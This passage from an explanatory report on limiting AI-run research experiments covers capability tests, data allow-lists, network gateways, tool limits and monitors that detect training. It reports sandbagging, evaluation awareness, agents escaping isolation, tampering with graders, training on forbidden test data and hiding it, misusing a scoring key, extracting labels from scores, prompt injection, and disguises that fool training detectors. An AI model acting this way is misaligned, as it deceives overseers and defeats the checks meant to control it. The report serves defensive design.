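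Amodei's example also applies to the agent threshold. If an agent can break out of its container or tamper with the scheduler, none of the other limits can reliably constrain it, so testing for this ability may matter more than testing for research skill.

In the 83 GPU-hour run from earlier, a checkpoint test would take place after each fifth of the training. The scheduler saves a checkpoint, pauses the run and frees its GPUs. A separate testing service loads a copy and evaluates it, so the agent can neither choose the questions nor see the answers. If the service finds that the score is below the stop line, the scheduler resumes training from the checkpoint. Otherwise, the scheduler locks the checkpoint and escalates the run to a person.

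The compute and time required depend on the test. A model with 1 billion parameters can answer a few hundred short questions in minutes. But if the laboratory wants to know whether the model can do research, each task might occupy a GPU for two hours, and 380 such tasks would take 760 GPU-hours, nine times as much as the training took. On 100 GPUs, each round would last about eight hours. Five rounds would extend a ten-hour job to more than two days.

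A laboratory would therefore do better to run a cheap test at each pause and save the expensive one for models near the stop line. It could also avoid the delay by letting training continue while the testing service works on a copy, but the model may then cross the stop line before the result arrives.

A model can also cross the threshold between two tests, so the stop line must sit below the score that the laboratory actually fears:

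stop line = threshold − margin for test error − largest expected rise between tests

If the threshold is 50%, the test is accurate to within five points, and similar runs have never gained more than six points between tests, training should stop once the model scores 39%. The six-point figure is the least reliable of these numbers, because past runs may be a poor guide. A small model trained from scratch usually improves gradually, but a strong model may gain a skill within a few hundred examples of fine-tuning.

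Unfinished models are also a problem because they perform worse than they soon could. Developers usually end training by making smaller and smaller changes to the weights, and scores often rise quickly during this phase. A model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions may not even attempt the test properly. Anyone who has the checkpoint could complete both steps with a small fraction of the original compute. The testing service should therefore complete them on a copy before testing it, which makes each pause longer.

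Testing for dangerous abilities is dangerous. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a hacking evaluation, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CzechCrunch reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. A testing service therefore needs to be at least as strongly isolated as the training run.

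### How many questions does the test need?

Even a perfectly honest test has sampling error. Its questions are a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked, and a model may do better or worse on a different sample. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual approximation is:

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that gets 45 of 100 questions right, the margin is 9.8 points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 55%. If the threshold is 50%, this result cannot show that the model is below it. The margin must shrink to five points, which requires:

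n = 1.96² × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 380 questions

That number assumes the model scores exactly 45%. A model whose true level is 45% will score higher than that about half the time, and the laboratory then cannot rule out 50%. The test needs about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below the threshold.

A cautious laboratory would let a run continue only if the whole interval lies below 50%. The table shows how the size of the test affects this rule.

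| Questions | Highest score that lets the run continue | Chance of stopping a model whose true level is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 46% |
| 380 | 45% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 47% | close to zero |

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. A model whose true level stays at 35% has about a one in eight chance of failing a single test of 100 questions. Over five such tests, each with fresh questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost half.

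Similar questions make the estimate even less precise. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, each group about the same piece of code, and a model that solves one question in a group tends to solve the others. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the test is only as informative as 33 independent questions, and the interval around 45% widens to roughly 28% to 62%. Asking the same questions several times reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but it does not make up for the similarity between questions.

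A laboratory can get a more precise result from a small test if the threshold is relative to another system's score. Suppose a trained model must remain weaker than the agent, and both take the same 100 questions. The agent solves 60 and the model solves 45. Treated as separate results, these scores differ by 15 points, with an interval of about 1 to 29. If a question-by-question comparison shows that the agent alone solved 20 questions and the model alone solved five, the interval narrows to about 6 to 24 points, because questions that both solved or both failed add no noise to the difference. Separate tests would need more than 200 questions each to produce an interval that narrow.

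Difficult research tasks are hard to produce in these numbers because each one may take an expert days to write and check. As a result, the tests that best resemble AI research tend to have the fewest tasks and the widest intervals.

### What a low score can hide

A laboratory has to bring out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a strong model look safe, however many questions the test has. The harness rewrite in RSIGym added 11 points to a model's score, more than the margin of error on a 100-question test. The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and a research agent that can check its own answers may use all ten. The testing service should therefore use the laboratory's best scaffold and allow as many attempts as the model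 would get in practice.

Cheating makes even the basic score ambiguous. In the July incident, the agents tried to break into the grader, the program that scored their work. In an ordinary test, an agent might edit a file of expected answers or find the solution online. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails 45. Its score is 40% if the laboratory counts cheating as failure, 47% if it leaves those 15 tasks out, and 55% if it counts every pass. The agent might have solved some of the 15 honestly had it been unable to cheat, so 40% probably understates its ability. A stopping rule should use the highest figure until someone has read the transcripts.

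A test can also become too easy. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, a formula that is more accurate for extreme scores puts its true failure rate between about 0.5% and 7%. A new model could fail far less often than its predecessor without a visible change in the score. This affects the agent threshold most, because research agents run on frontier models. Small experimental models are more likely to fall in the range where a test still distinguishes between them.

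Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document describing the consequences of their score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 34% correctly when the document said that a score above 50% would lead the developer to remove the model's arithmetic skills, and 99% when good performance had no such penalty. The researchers set up this conflict on purpose, and the models are now old. But a model threshold creates much the same incentive, because a high score has consequences for the model.

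The agent may have a similar incentive. If a score above 50% stops a run, an agent could keep its run going by submitting a weaker checkpoint or training the model to fail questions that resemble the test. It could do this without intending to deceive, because agents that a laboratory rewards for completed experiments may learn to prefer methods that keep the measured score low. The testing service should therefore take checkpoints directly from the scheduler.

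The AI Futures Project suggests two remedies for sandbagging. Evaluators could fine-tune a copy of the model on AI research tasks, so that it gets into the habit of trying, and AI auditors could search the company's research records for signs that anyone trained the model to underperform. The group also wants some of the tests to be private. It thinks these measures would probably detect sandbagging but offers no experiments.

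There is some evidence that fine-tuning can recover a hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the skill without the password. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, though less reliably. These models were not trying to resist the fine-tuning, but a model that deliberately held back might. Good demonstrations are also scarce for the tasks that matter here, because a single example of frontier research could take a person weeks to produce.

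Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Laboratories can make tests more realistic by building them from records of their agents' own work, but newer models will probably be better at spotting tests. A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch is unlikely to recognise a test, so the concern applies mainly to agents and to fine-tuned versions of strong models.

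Apart from sampling error, these faults mainly make a test understate a model's ability. A high score that holds up after a check for cheating and leaked questions is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. A laboratory can stop a run or disqualify an agent because of a high score, but it should not raise a compute cap or unlock a wider class because of a low one.

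### Ability and behaviour

Even a perfect capability score would not measure what a model tends to do with its abilities. The AI Futures Project treats capability as an imperfect substitute for risk. Ideally, in its view, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries, and that the estimates would depend on the assessors' judgement.

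Tests can contribute only a little to such an estimate. If an agent makes no attempt to break its limits in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of attempts is roughly 3 ÷ n. It takes about 300 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. If a laboratory had 30,000 agents at work, as Anthropic did in August, a rate of one in 10,000 per task would still mean about three attempts if each agent completed one task. The bound also applies to real work only if the agent behaves the same way there as it does in the trials.

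InfoCom reports that Amodei's fifth principle would allow training to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching improvements in safeguards. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block training but expects people to dispute when to use it, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. A laboratory faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can enforce a GPU-hour cap without debate, but if a test score falls near the threshold, people will argue about the scaffold, the questions and what would be lost by stopping.

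That argument should not be left to the team whose run has stopped. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, objects that nobody outside a data centre can observe a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. Amodei's answer is to put outside evaluators inside the company, where they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows its stated practices (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Such evaluators could keep a private set of questions and retest a random selection of the checkpoints that passed. If the checkpoints consistently scored higher on the retests than on the laboratory's own tests, the laboratory would have to lower its stop line or suspend the class.

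## Which data, tools and network connections can be allowed or blocked?

Limits on data, tools and network connections can be simple to check, because a file is either on an approved list or not, whereas people can argue about whether a test score is low enough. The hypothetical class at the start let a run read three named datasets and gave it no internet connection, and ordinary software can enforce both rules. Such limits are harder to apply when an agent writes new files, finds an unexpected use for a permitted tool, or needs something from outside that nobody thought to list.

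### How a storage service recognises an approved file

An allow-list names what a run may use and forbids everything else. Hashes are a better way to identify files on the list than file names, because anyone can save new contents under an old name. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

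When a person approves a dataset, the storage service records its fingerprint. When a run asks for the dataset, the service calculates the fingerprint again and refuses the request if the two differ. If they match, the run can read the file but not change it. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on computational biology, used a read-only folder, so agents had to copy a file to a work folder before they could modify it.

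Fingerprints work much better for allowing files than for blocking them. If a class bans a particular file, an agent can add a space to it, which changes the fingerprint, and the altered copy will pass. Under an allow-list, the same edit makes the file unusable. A match proves only that the file is the one somebody approved, so that person needs to check its contents before approving it.

Labelling data as reserved does not stop an agent from reading it, so reserved data needs read permissions as well. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes an autonomous research program he used to build software that recognises live performances by the band Goose. He reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test, and a data file labelled them as reserved, but the program opened 22 of them while it was still choosing its method. This is one person's account of his own project,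 but a storage service can easily prevent the problem by withholding the recordings until someone logs their release.

Even correct permissions would not have prevented another of his problems, because the program was allowed to use every file involved. It learned from pairs of recordings and divided the pairs at random between training and testing, so the same performance could appear in both. To catch this mistake, a check has to compare the performances in the two sets and reject any overlap.

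### Files that the agent writes

A list of approved files doesn't cover data that the agent generates. In the arithmetic experiment from the first section, the agent reorders the examples in an approved dataset and saves the result as a new file, whose fingerprint is not on the list. If the storage service rejects the file, the agent can't run even this harmless experiment. But if the service accepts anything the agent has written, the agent can copy forbidden text into a new file and train on that.

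The lineage record described earlier allows a rule between these extremes if it lists every file a job opened and every model it queried. A new file is acceptable if all of those sources are. For example, the rule allows a reordered copy of an approved dataset but blocks a file that mixes that dataset with answers from an unapproved model.

A job that opens ten files inherits the restrictions on all ten, even if it uses only one. Once it opens a restricted file, everything it writes afterwards is restricted too, so agents should handle restricted data in separate jobs.

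Lineage records also help with cleanup. Meiklejohn abandoned two lines of research and had their files removed from the project folder, but 1,120 generated files survived in shared storage. A later line of work loaded 131 of them while calculating a numerical cutoff. Removing them barely changed the result, but he had no complete record of where the files had come from. With such a record, a laboratory that withdraws a dataset can also find and delete everything derived from it.

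An agent can write training examples from memory, and these may include material from a forbidden test that was in its model's training data. The ledger will correctly show that the agent wrote the file, but not where the content came from.

### Written rules about data

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when rules on data are mostly instructions. Each agent received a small open model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and had to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. Each agent had unrestricted internet access and one H100 for ten hours, a twentieth of the hypothetical class limit. The models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on average, compared with 7.5% before this training and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained.

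The agents could use any training data except the test's own questions and answers. They could train only the model they had received, and they could not change the scoring program. Some tests needed an OpenAI API key to score answers, and the agents could not use that key for anything else. After each run, a separate AI agent checked the code for forbidden data or models. Flagged runs received the original model's score.

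Agents often mentioned the rules and mostly followed them, but an audit of newly tested agents produced 23 flags for forbidden data across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Eight of the Opus 4.6 flags concerned HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, although only 12 of the 84 runs used that test.

These counts are approximate. Rank and colleagues warn that the AI judge can miss violations and flag honest work, and they don't report its error rate. The kinds of violation are more useful than the counts for designing an experiment class, because each kind calls for a different control.

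| What an agent did | Control outside the agent |
|---|---|
| Downloaded the test and trained on it | Dataset allow-list |
| Pasted test questions into a script as "synthetic" examples | Text comparison, which catches only close copies |
| Studied the questions its model failed and wrote training data to match | Scoring service that returns only a total |
| Trained on a public dataset that contained test problems | Check of the contents before approval |
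| Submitted a ready-made model instead of training one | Lineage check on the submitted weights |
| Used the scoring key to generate training data | Scoring service that keeps the key |

A dataset allow-list would have stopped the most common violation, but only if the person approving the data had checked it carefully. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the questions of BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions under the name "train", which the agent often failed to notice and a hurried reviewer could easily miss too.

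Text comparison is the weakest control in the table. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own filter, which searched the training data for the names of more than 70 functions from HumanEval. In another, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of functions it had taken from the test and left their logic unchanged, so a filter that looks for exact names would miss them. Software can find copied text, but someone has to judge whether a rewritten problem is still the same.

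The misuse of the key shows why a service should hold it. About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's API. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

An experiment at Anthropic used a stronger barrier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model had to decide which of two chat replies was better. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion.

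They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with true labels − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it had the true labels. A training method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for five days, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and with a different rough direction to explore. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. In 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at best. Each of the agents' training runs took under two hours, so a class with a limit of 200 GPU-hours per run would easily have allowed these runs.

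The researchers removed all true labels from the sandboxes. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which compared them with the labels and returned the PGR. This worked as a read restriction, because no agent could open the answer file.

The agents still obtained some of the answers, because a score reveals information about the labels. An agent can submit its predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score rises, the new answer is right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method with many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that set a run's starting point) and kept the result that happened to score best.

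On a separate coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct. The agents wrote tests and ran the programs instead, which gave them the labels without help from either model. File permissions could not have prevented this, because the agents were allowed to run code.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent may ask for a score suppressed the tricks only at an extremely tight limit of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

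Part of the reason is the advantage of picking the best of many runs, as in InnovationEval. By luck alone, the best of 1,000 submissions will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.5 for 100 submissions and 1.5 for ten. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of this advantage.

A second set of questions that agents can never practise on gives a better check. Wen and colleagues recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets, and their own results show why. When they tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding, the best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding. Another of the top methods gained half a point, which was within the noise, when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that agents can raise a score cheaply, but weaker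 evidence that they found a generally useful method.

### Limits on a tool's arguments, on each call and on the total

A tool is a function that an agent can call, and its arguments are the values the agent supplies, such as a file name or a number of hours. Permission to use a tool is usually too broad unless it also limits these arguments.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Perplexity with three kinds of limit that also suit experiments. The system limits the values an argument may take, the amount in a single call, and the total over many calls.

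| Limit | Everyday example | Example for an experiment class |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an argument | Send email only to one named address | Start only from weights on the approved list |
| Amount in one call | Transfer at most $200 | Request at most 200 GPU-hours |
| Total over many calls | Send at most three emails | Submit at most ten sets of predictions for scoring |

In RATION, a language model reads the user's request before work begins and turns it into limits of this kind. An ordinary program then checks every tool call before it runs and keeps the running totals. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a price quote and confirm receipt to one address, but the quote contains a hidden instruction to forward it to an "external auditor". If the agent obeys, the program blocks the email because the auditor's address is not on the list, regardless of why the agent tried to send it.

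The system also derives softer limits from records of similar tasks. It counts tool calls, state-changing calls and tokens, and sets a threshold for each at the level that 95% of past tasks stayed below. When an agent reaches a threshold, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. After five warnings, the threshold is 7.6 times its original value. This increase is reasonable for an office assistant whose task runs long, but an experiment class would also need a fixed maximum.

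Du and colleagues tested the system mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. They added the limits one kind at a time on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended office and web tasks.

| Limits in force | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 53.7% |
| On single calls | 22.4% |
| Also on totals | 9.1% |
| Also on which tools the agent may use | 5.9% |
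| Also the softer thresholds | 1.4% |

Keeping totals across calls more than halved the number of attacks that got past the limits on single calls. For example, an attacker can make an agent restart a service repeatedly, where each restart is permitted but together they keep the service offline. The agents remained about as good at completing the user's task while under attack. On a harder set of tests called DTap, however, 16.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 38.7% without the system.

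These percentages are weak evidence about research agents, because in the tests the danger comes from outside text and the user's request is trustworthy. One small test is closer to the situation of a research agent whose experiment keeps failing. A web page that the agent needed was missing, and no attacker was involved. Agents without protection went beyond what the user had authorised in 83% of runs, for example by probing other addresses, while agents with RATION never did.

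A laboratory could leave out the language model that writes the limits, because people write them when they approve the class. The laboratory would still need tools that take a few well-defined arguments. A command line is not such a tool, since its argument can be any program. The agent can keep its command line if everything that needs a limit goes through narrow services, as in RSIGym.

### Machines, accounts and agents acquired during a run

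Some tool calls produce things that can take or enable later actions, such as a rented computer, an account, a password or another agent. Limiting the call does not determine what these things are allowed to do. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated machine with read-only access. The price is within the limit and the receipt matches the order, but the machine comes with an administrator's password and an outside network connection. The checks on the purchase would not reveal either one.

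Spending limits also don't stop an agent from gaining helpers or access at no net cost. An agent allowed one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. It could also buy access to a service and get a refund, but may still have a working password afterward.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate permission to acquire something from permission to use it. The agent proposes a purchase, and the system reserves the money and places the order. Whatever arrives goes into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. A program then checks with the supplier what the new resource can do. The system activates the resource only if its powers, combined with those the agent already has, stay within the limits. It checks the combination because two powers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a class might let an agent read sensitive data or publish on the internet,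 but not both.

After activation, the agent receives a reference to the password rather than the password itself. The reference works only through a broker, which checks each use. Cloud companies already have parts of such a system. Amazon's cloud, for instance, requires one permission to launch a machine and another to give that machine a particular role.

In prepared tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases with real containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, and their safety proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the supplier's information is authentic. Suppliers may not be ready for this system, since none of the 32 items that Zhu and Wang audited from five sources contained everything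 needed for an activation decision.

A first version of an experiment class could avoid most of this by forbidding purchases and new accounts. Helper agents are harder to forbid because many scaffolds rely on them. If an agent with 200 GPU-hours starts four helpers and each receives another 200, the group has 1,000 GPU-hours. The authorisation service should instead deduct each helper's budget from the parent's, and give each helper its own key with no permission that the parent lacks.

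### A network gateway, step by step

Cutting off the internet is the simplest network limit, but it also blocks software packages, manuals and public data. Full access lets agents look up solutions to the tasks they are tested on. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that this is the most frequent loophole in its test of command-line skills.

BixBench3 uses a design between the two. Its agents receive raw data from published biology studies and must reproduce the results, so they need software and reference data but must not see the original papers. Each agent works in a container, and a separate gateway handles all its web traffic.

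When an agent needs a Python package, the gateway checks the download address against a standing allow-list of package repositories and similar infrastructure. If the address is on the list, the gateway allows the download without the agent having to ask anyone.

If the agent needs a reference genome from a site that is not on the list, it calls a request tool with the exact address and a short reason, and a language model decides whether to allow access. The model routinely approves requests for material such as reference genomes, manuals and the source code of analysis tools. It never approves requests for material such as published papers or processed results from published datasets. The agent's instructions describe these categories in advance so that it doesn't waste time on requests that will be refused.

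After an approval, the system can either add the site to the gateway's allow-list and have the agent repeat its download, or download the one file itself and place it in the agent's workspace. The second method grants much less access. For example, the main public file server of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information holds both reference genomes and processed results from published studies. If approving a request for a genome opened the whole server, the gateway would no longer block the forbidden results.

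Checking an address against the list and delivering an approved file are mechanical steps. If the list and the gateway are set up correctly, the same request always gets the same answer. The language model has to judge whether an unlisted page could reveal the results, and it can block a harmless page or allow one that reveals them. Koch and colleagues give no error rate for these judgements. Their benchmark measures how well agents do biology, and the best model reproduced 48% of the requested results.

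A laboratory that copied this design would need to measure the error rate itself. It could write 300 requests that should be refused and count how many the model approves. If the model approves none, the true error rate is probably below 1%, as with the 300 clean trials in the previous section. Even that may be too high, because if agents make 2,000 forbidden requests a day, a 1% error rate lets 20 through. The test requests should also include persuasive false reasons, because the agent writes the justification that the model reads.

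The laboratory can also limit the harm from mistakes by letting the language model approve only single files below a certain size. Anything larger, including a whole site, would go to a person. If people keep approving the same kind of request, they can add it to the standing list when they next renew the class.

The standing list also needs care, because public package collections accept contributions from almost anyone, and a package can run code as soon as an agent installs it. It is safer to keep an internal copy of the packages that people have approved, with a fingerprint for each. The gateway should also treat sending and receiving differently, since an agent that needs to download packages rarely has a reason to upload anything.

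### Testing the limits from inside

In 2026, agents at several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crossed limits that their developers had intended to isolate them. An enforceable limit therefore also needs a test that its configuration works as intended. A gateway with a perfect allow-list can still fail to isolate an agent if somebody has connected the container to the wrong network.

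Before a class opens, a script should attempt forbidden actions from the same kind of container the agents use, because reading the configuration files may not reveal mistakes in how the parts fit together. The script could try to open a reserved dataset, load unapproved weights, request 201 GPU-hours, contact an unlisted site and create a second key. Every attempt should fail, and a matching permitted action should succeed, since a broken scheduler that refuses everything would otherwise pass. The script should also run with the gateway switched off, to confirm that traffic stops.

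Configurations change often, so a single test at the start is soon out of date. The laboratory can take a fingerprint of the whole configuration, as it does for a dataset, and have the scheduler block new runs until that exact version has passed the test. Each run's log should include the same fingerprint so a reviewer can tell which limits were in force.

A script tests only the workarounds its author has thought of. Wen and colleagues predicted none of the tricks their agents used, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. A laboratory should therefore also pay skilled people, perhaps helped by agents, to look for ways around the limits in a copy of the system that contains no real weights or data. The laboratory should then add each workaround they find to the script.

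## Can a monitor tell what a run is for?

Software can check which files a run opened, whatever the run's purpose, but some limits depend on the kind of work being done. A class might allow agents to run models but not train them, allow only safety research, or allow only the experiment described in the agent's plan. To enforce such limits, a monitor has to infer what a run is doing from the traces it leaves.

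### What each signal can establish

Suppose an agent declares the 83 GPU-hour experiment from earlier, training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens. A laboratory could check that declaration against several signals.

| Signal | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job configuration | Which GPUs, files and starting weights the run requested | The program may ignore its own settings |
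| Code | Which operations the program can perform | The program may write more code while running |
| Hardware use | Whether the chips are busy, and roughly how hard | Very different experiments can look alike |
| Communication between chips | Whether many GPUs are working on one job | Some training methods need little communication |
| Loss curve | Whether a model is learning, and whether it started from scratch | The agent's own code usually reports it |
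| Agent logs | The agent's stated reasons | They may be incomplete or false |

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with random weights does no better than chance, so if there are 50,000 possible tokens, its loss starts near ln(50,000) ≈ 10.8. A trained language model usually starts around 2 or 3 on ordinary text. If a run declared "from scratch" starts at 2.5, it almost certainly began from trained weights. A testing service can recalculate the loss from a saved checkpoint, so the monitor does not have to rely on the agent's code.

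Memory use is a weaker clue. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB for the weights and related values. If a job declared at that size occupies 60 GB, the model may be larger than declared, but the program may instead be processing a lot of text at once or have reserved memory it doesn't need.

### Training or inference?

Most published classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) distinguish training a model from running one, because proposed treaties restrict training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, which track measures such as power, temperature and memory use. Software can read them once a second without slowing the job. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to recognise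 those disguises.

The operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could report false values or replay readings from a permitted job. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables and taking 10 million readings a second. They found that training was easiest to recognise by the brief dip in power when the program updates the weights.

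Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose a way to detect large training runs from a meter on a whole facility's power supply. These runs alternate about once a second between calculation, which draws a lot of power, and communication between chips, which draws less. The method tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. They tested it on simulated power readings because they had no measurements from a real data centre.

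| Study | What the classifier saw | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 30 seconds of counter readings, from nine GPU models | 98.9% of training detected, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Five seconds of probe readings, from one H200 GPU | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
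| Kimpson and colleagues | Five minutes of simulated facility power | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | As little as 27% detected, but at least 87% over a full day |

In the first two rows, the hardest disguise to detect was one that was new to the classifier. Once Rahman and Tajdari added examples of a disguise to the training data, the classifier detected it every time. The added rule in the second row is less reassuring than it looks, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed it for that particular disguise.

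The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdowns applied to the 83 GPU-hour run, it would need between 115 and 270 GPU-hours, so some disguised versions would still fit under a limit of 200.

The facility meter is little use for policing small experiments. In the simulation, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs continued in the background whether or not the large run was present, and a good detector had to ignore them. Most pre-approved experiments would be part of that background. A meter could still help enforce a ban on successor-scale training, although Kimpson and colleagues warn that it detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off.

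A laboratory can often do without a classifier. If a class permits only inference, the laboratory can keep the weights on a service that answers the agent's queries and give the agent no GPU of its own. This leaves the agent without the weights or hardware to train a model. A classifier is still useful for checking that nobody has bypassed the service.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more from computation during inference and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, so a class that forbids training must say whether a job that spends 95% of its time generating text and 5% updating weights counts as training.

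### Work that does not match the plan

An agent can also misuse computing power by running inference. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents might use computing power meant for experiments to look for ways around the laboratory's monitors, for example, or to copy their own software to other machines. A power probe would show little unusual, because a model uses the chip in much the same way whether it is writing an attack or a training script.

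The detection tools they recommend are meant for "egregious" misuse, such as research on weapons of mass destruction or the use of large amounts of compute in unintended ways, whether for training, experiments or inference. A developer therefore doesn't have to classify every small job. They also want a plan for restricting an agent's access after suspicious activity and shutting the agent down if necessary.

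Simple accounting can catch some of this misuse. Suppose a cluster delivers 100,000 GPU-hours in a day and its registered runs account for 97,000. Someone has to explain the other 3,000, which would be enough for 36 of the small training runs. They may have gone to crashed jobs or to unregistered work.

This comparison works only if the figure for delivered compute is correct. In the most serious case Clymer and colleagues describe, agents tamper with the servers so that developers no longer know what code is running. The researchers compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. An independent power probe would help here because it could show that a chip was busy when the scheduler listed no job.

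Accounting cannot detect misuse inside a registered run. To detect it, a monitor has to compare the run's plan with its code, logs and measurements. One metric Chan and colleagues propose is how compute is distributed across categories such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments and internal inference. They expect companies to track total compute closely already, because it costs so much, but they say that systems to classify how it is used still had to be developed. They suggest one classifier for cluster jobs and another for agent and chat logs.

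Even if those classifiers were perfect, their categories would be too broad to show whether a run belongs to a pre-approved class. If an agent declares an arithmetic experiment and instead trains a model to write persuasive messages, the classifiers may label either run an "experiment". A language model could compare the plan with the code and list any discrepancies, but it will sometimes flag honest work, as the AI judge in PostTrainBench did.

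### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a small rate of false alarms is a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose agents start 10,000 runs a day and one of them is outside the class. A monitor detects 95% of such runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate runs. On an average day, this gives:

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each, the alarms take 50 hours a day, more than six people's full-time work. The result depends heavily on how common violations are.

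| Runs outside the class per day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The same monitor can therefore work well against a common mistake, such as using the wrong version of a dataset, and be almost useless on its own against rare sabotage.

This problem can be hard to see in published results because tests usually include many examples of what the classifier is meant to detect. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. If only one job in 10,000 were training, the same error rates would produce about 310 false alarms for each true one.

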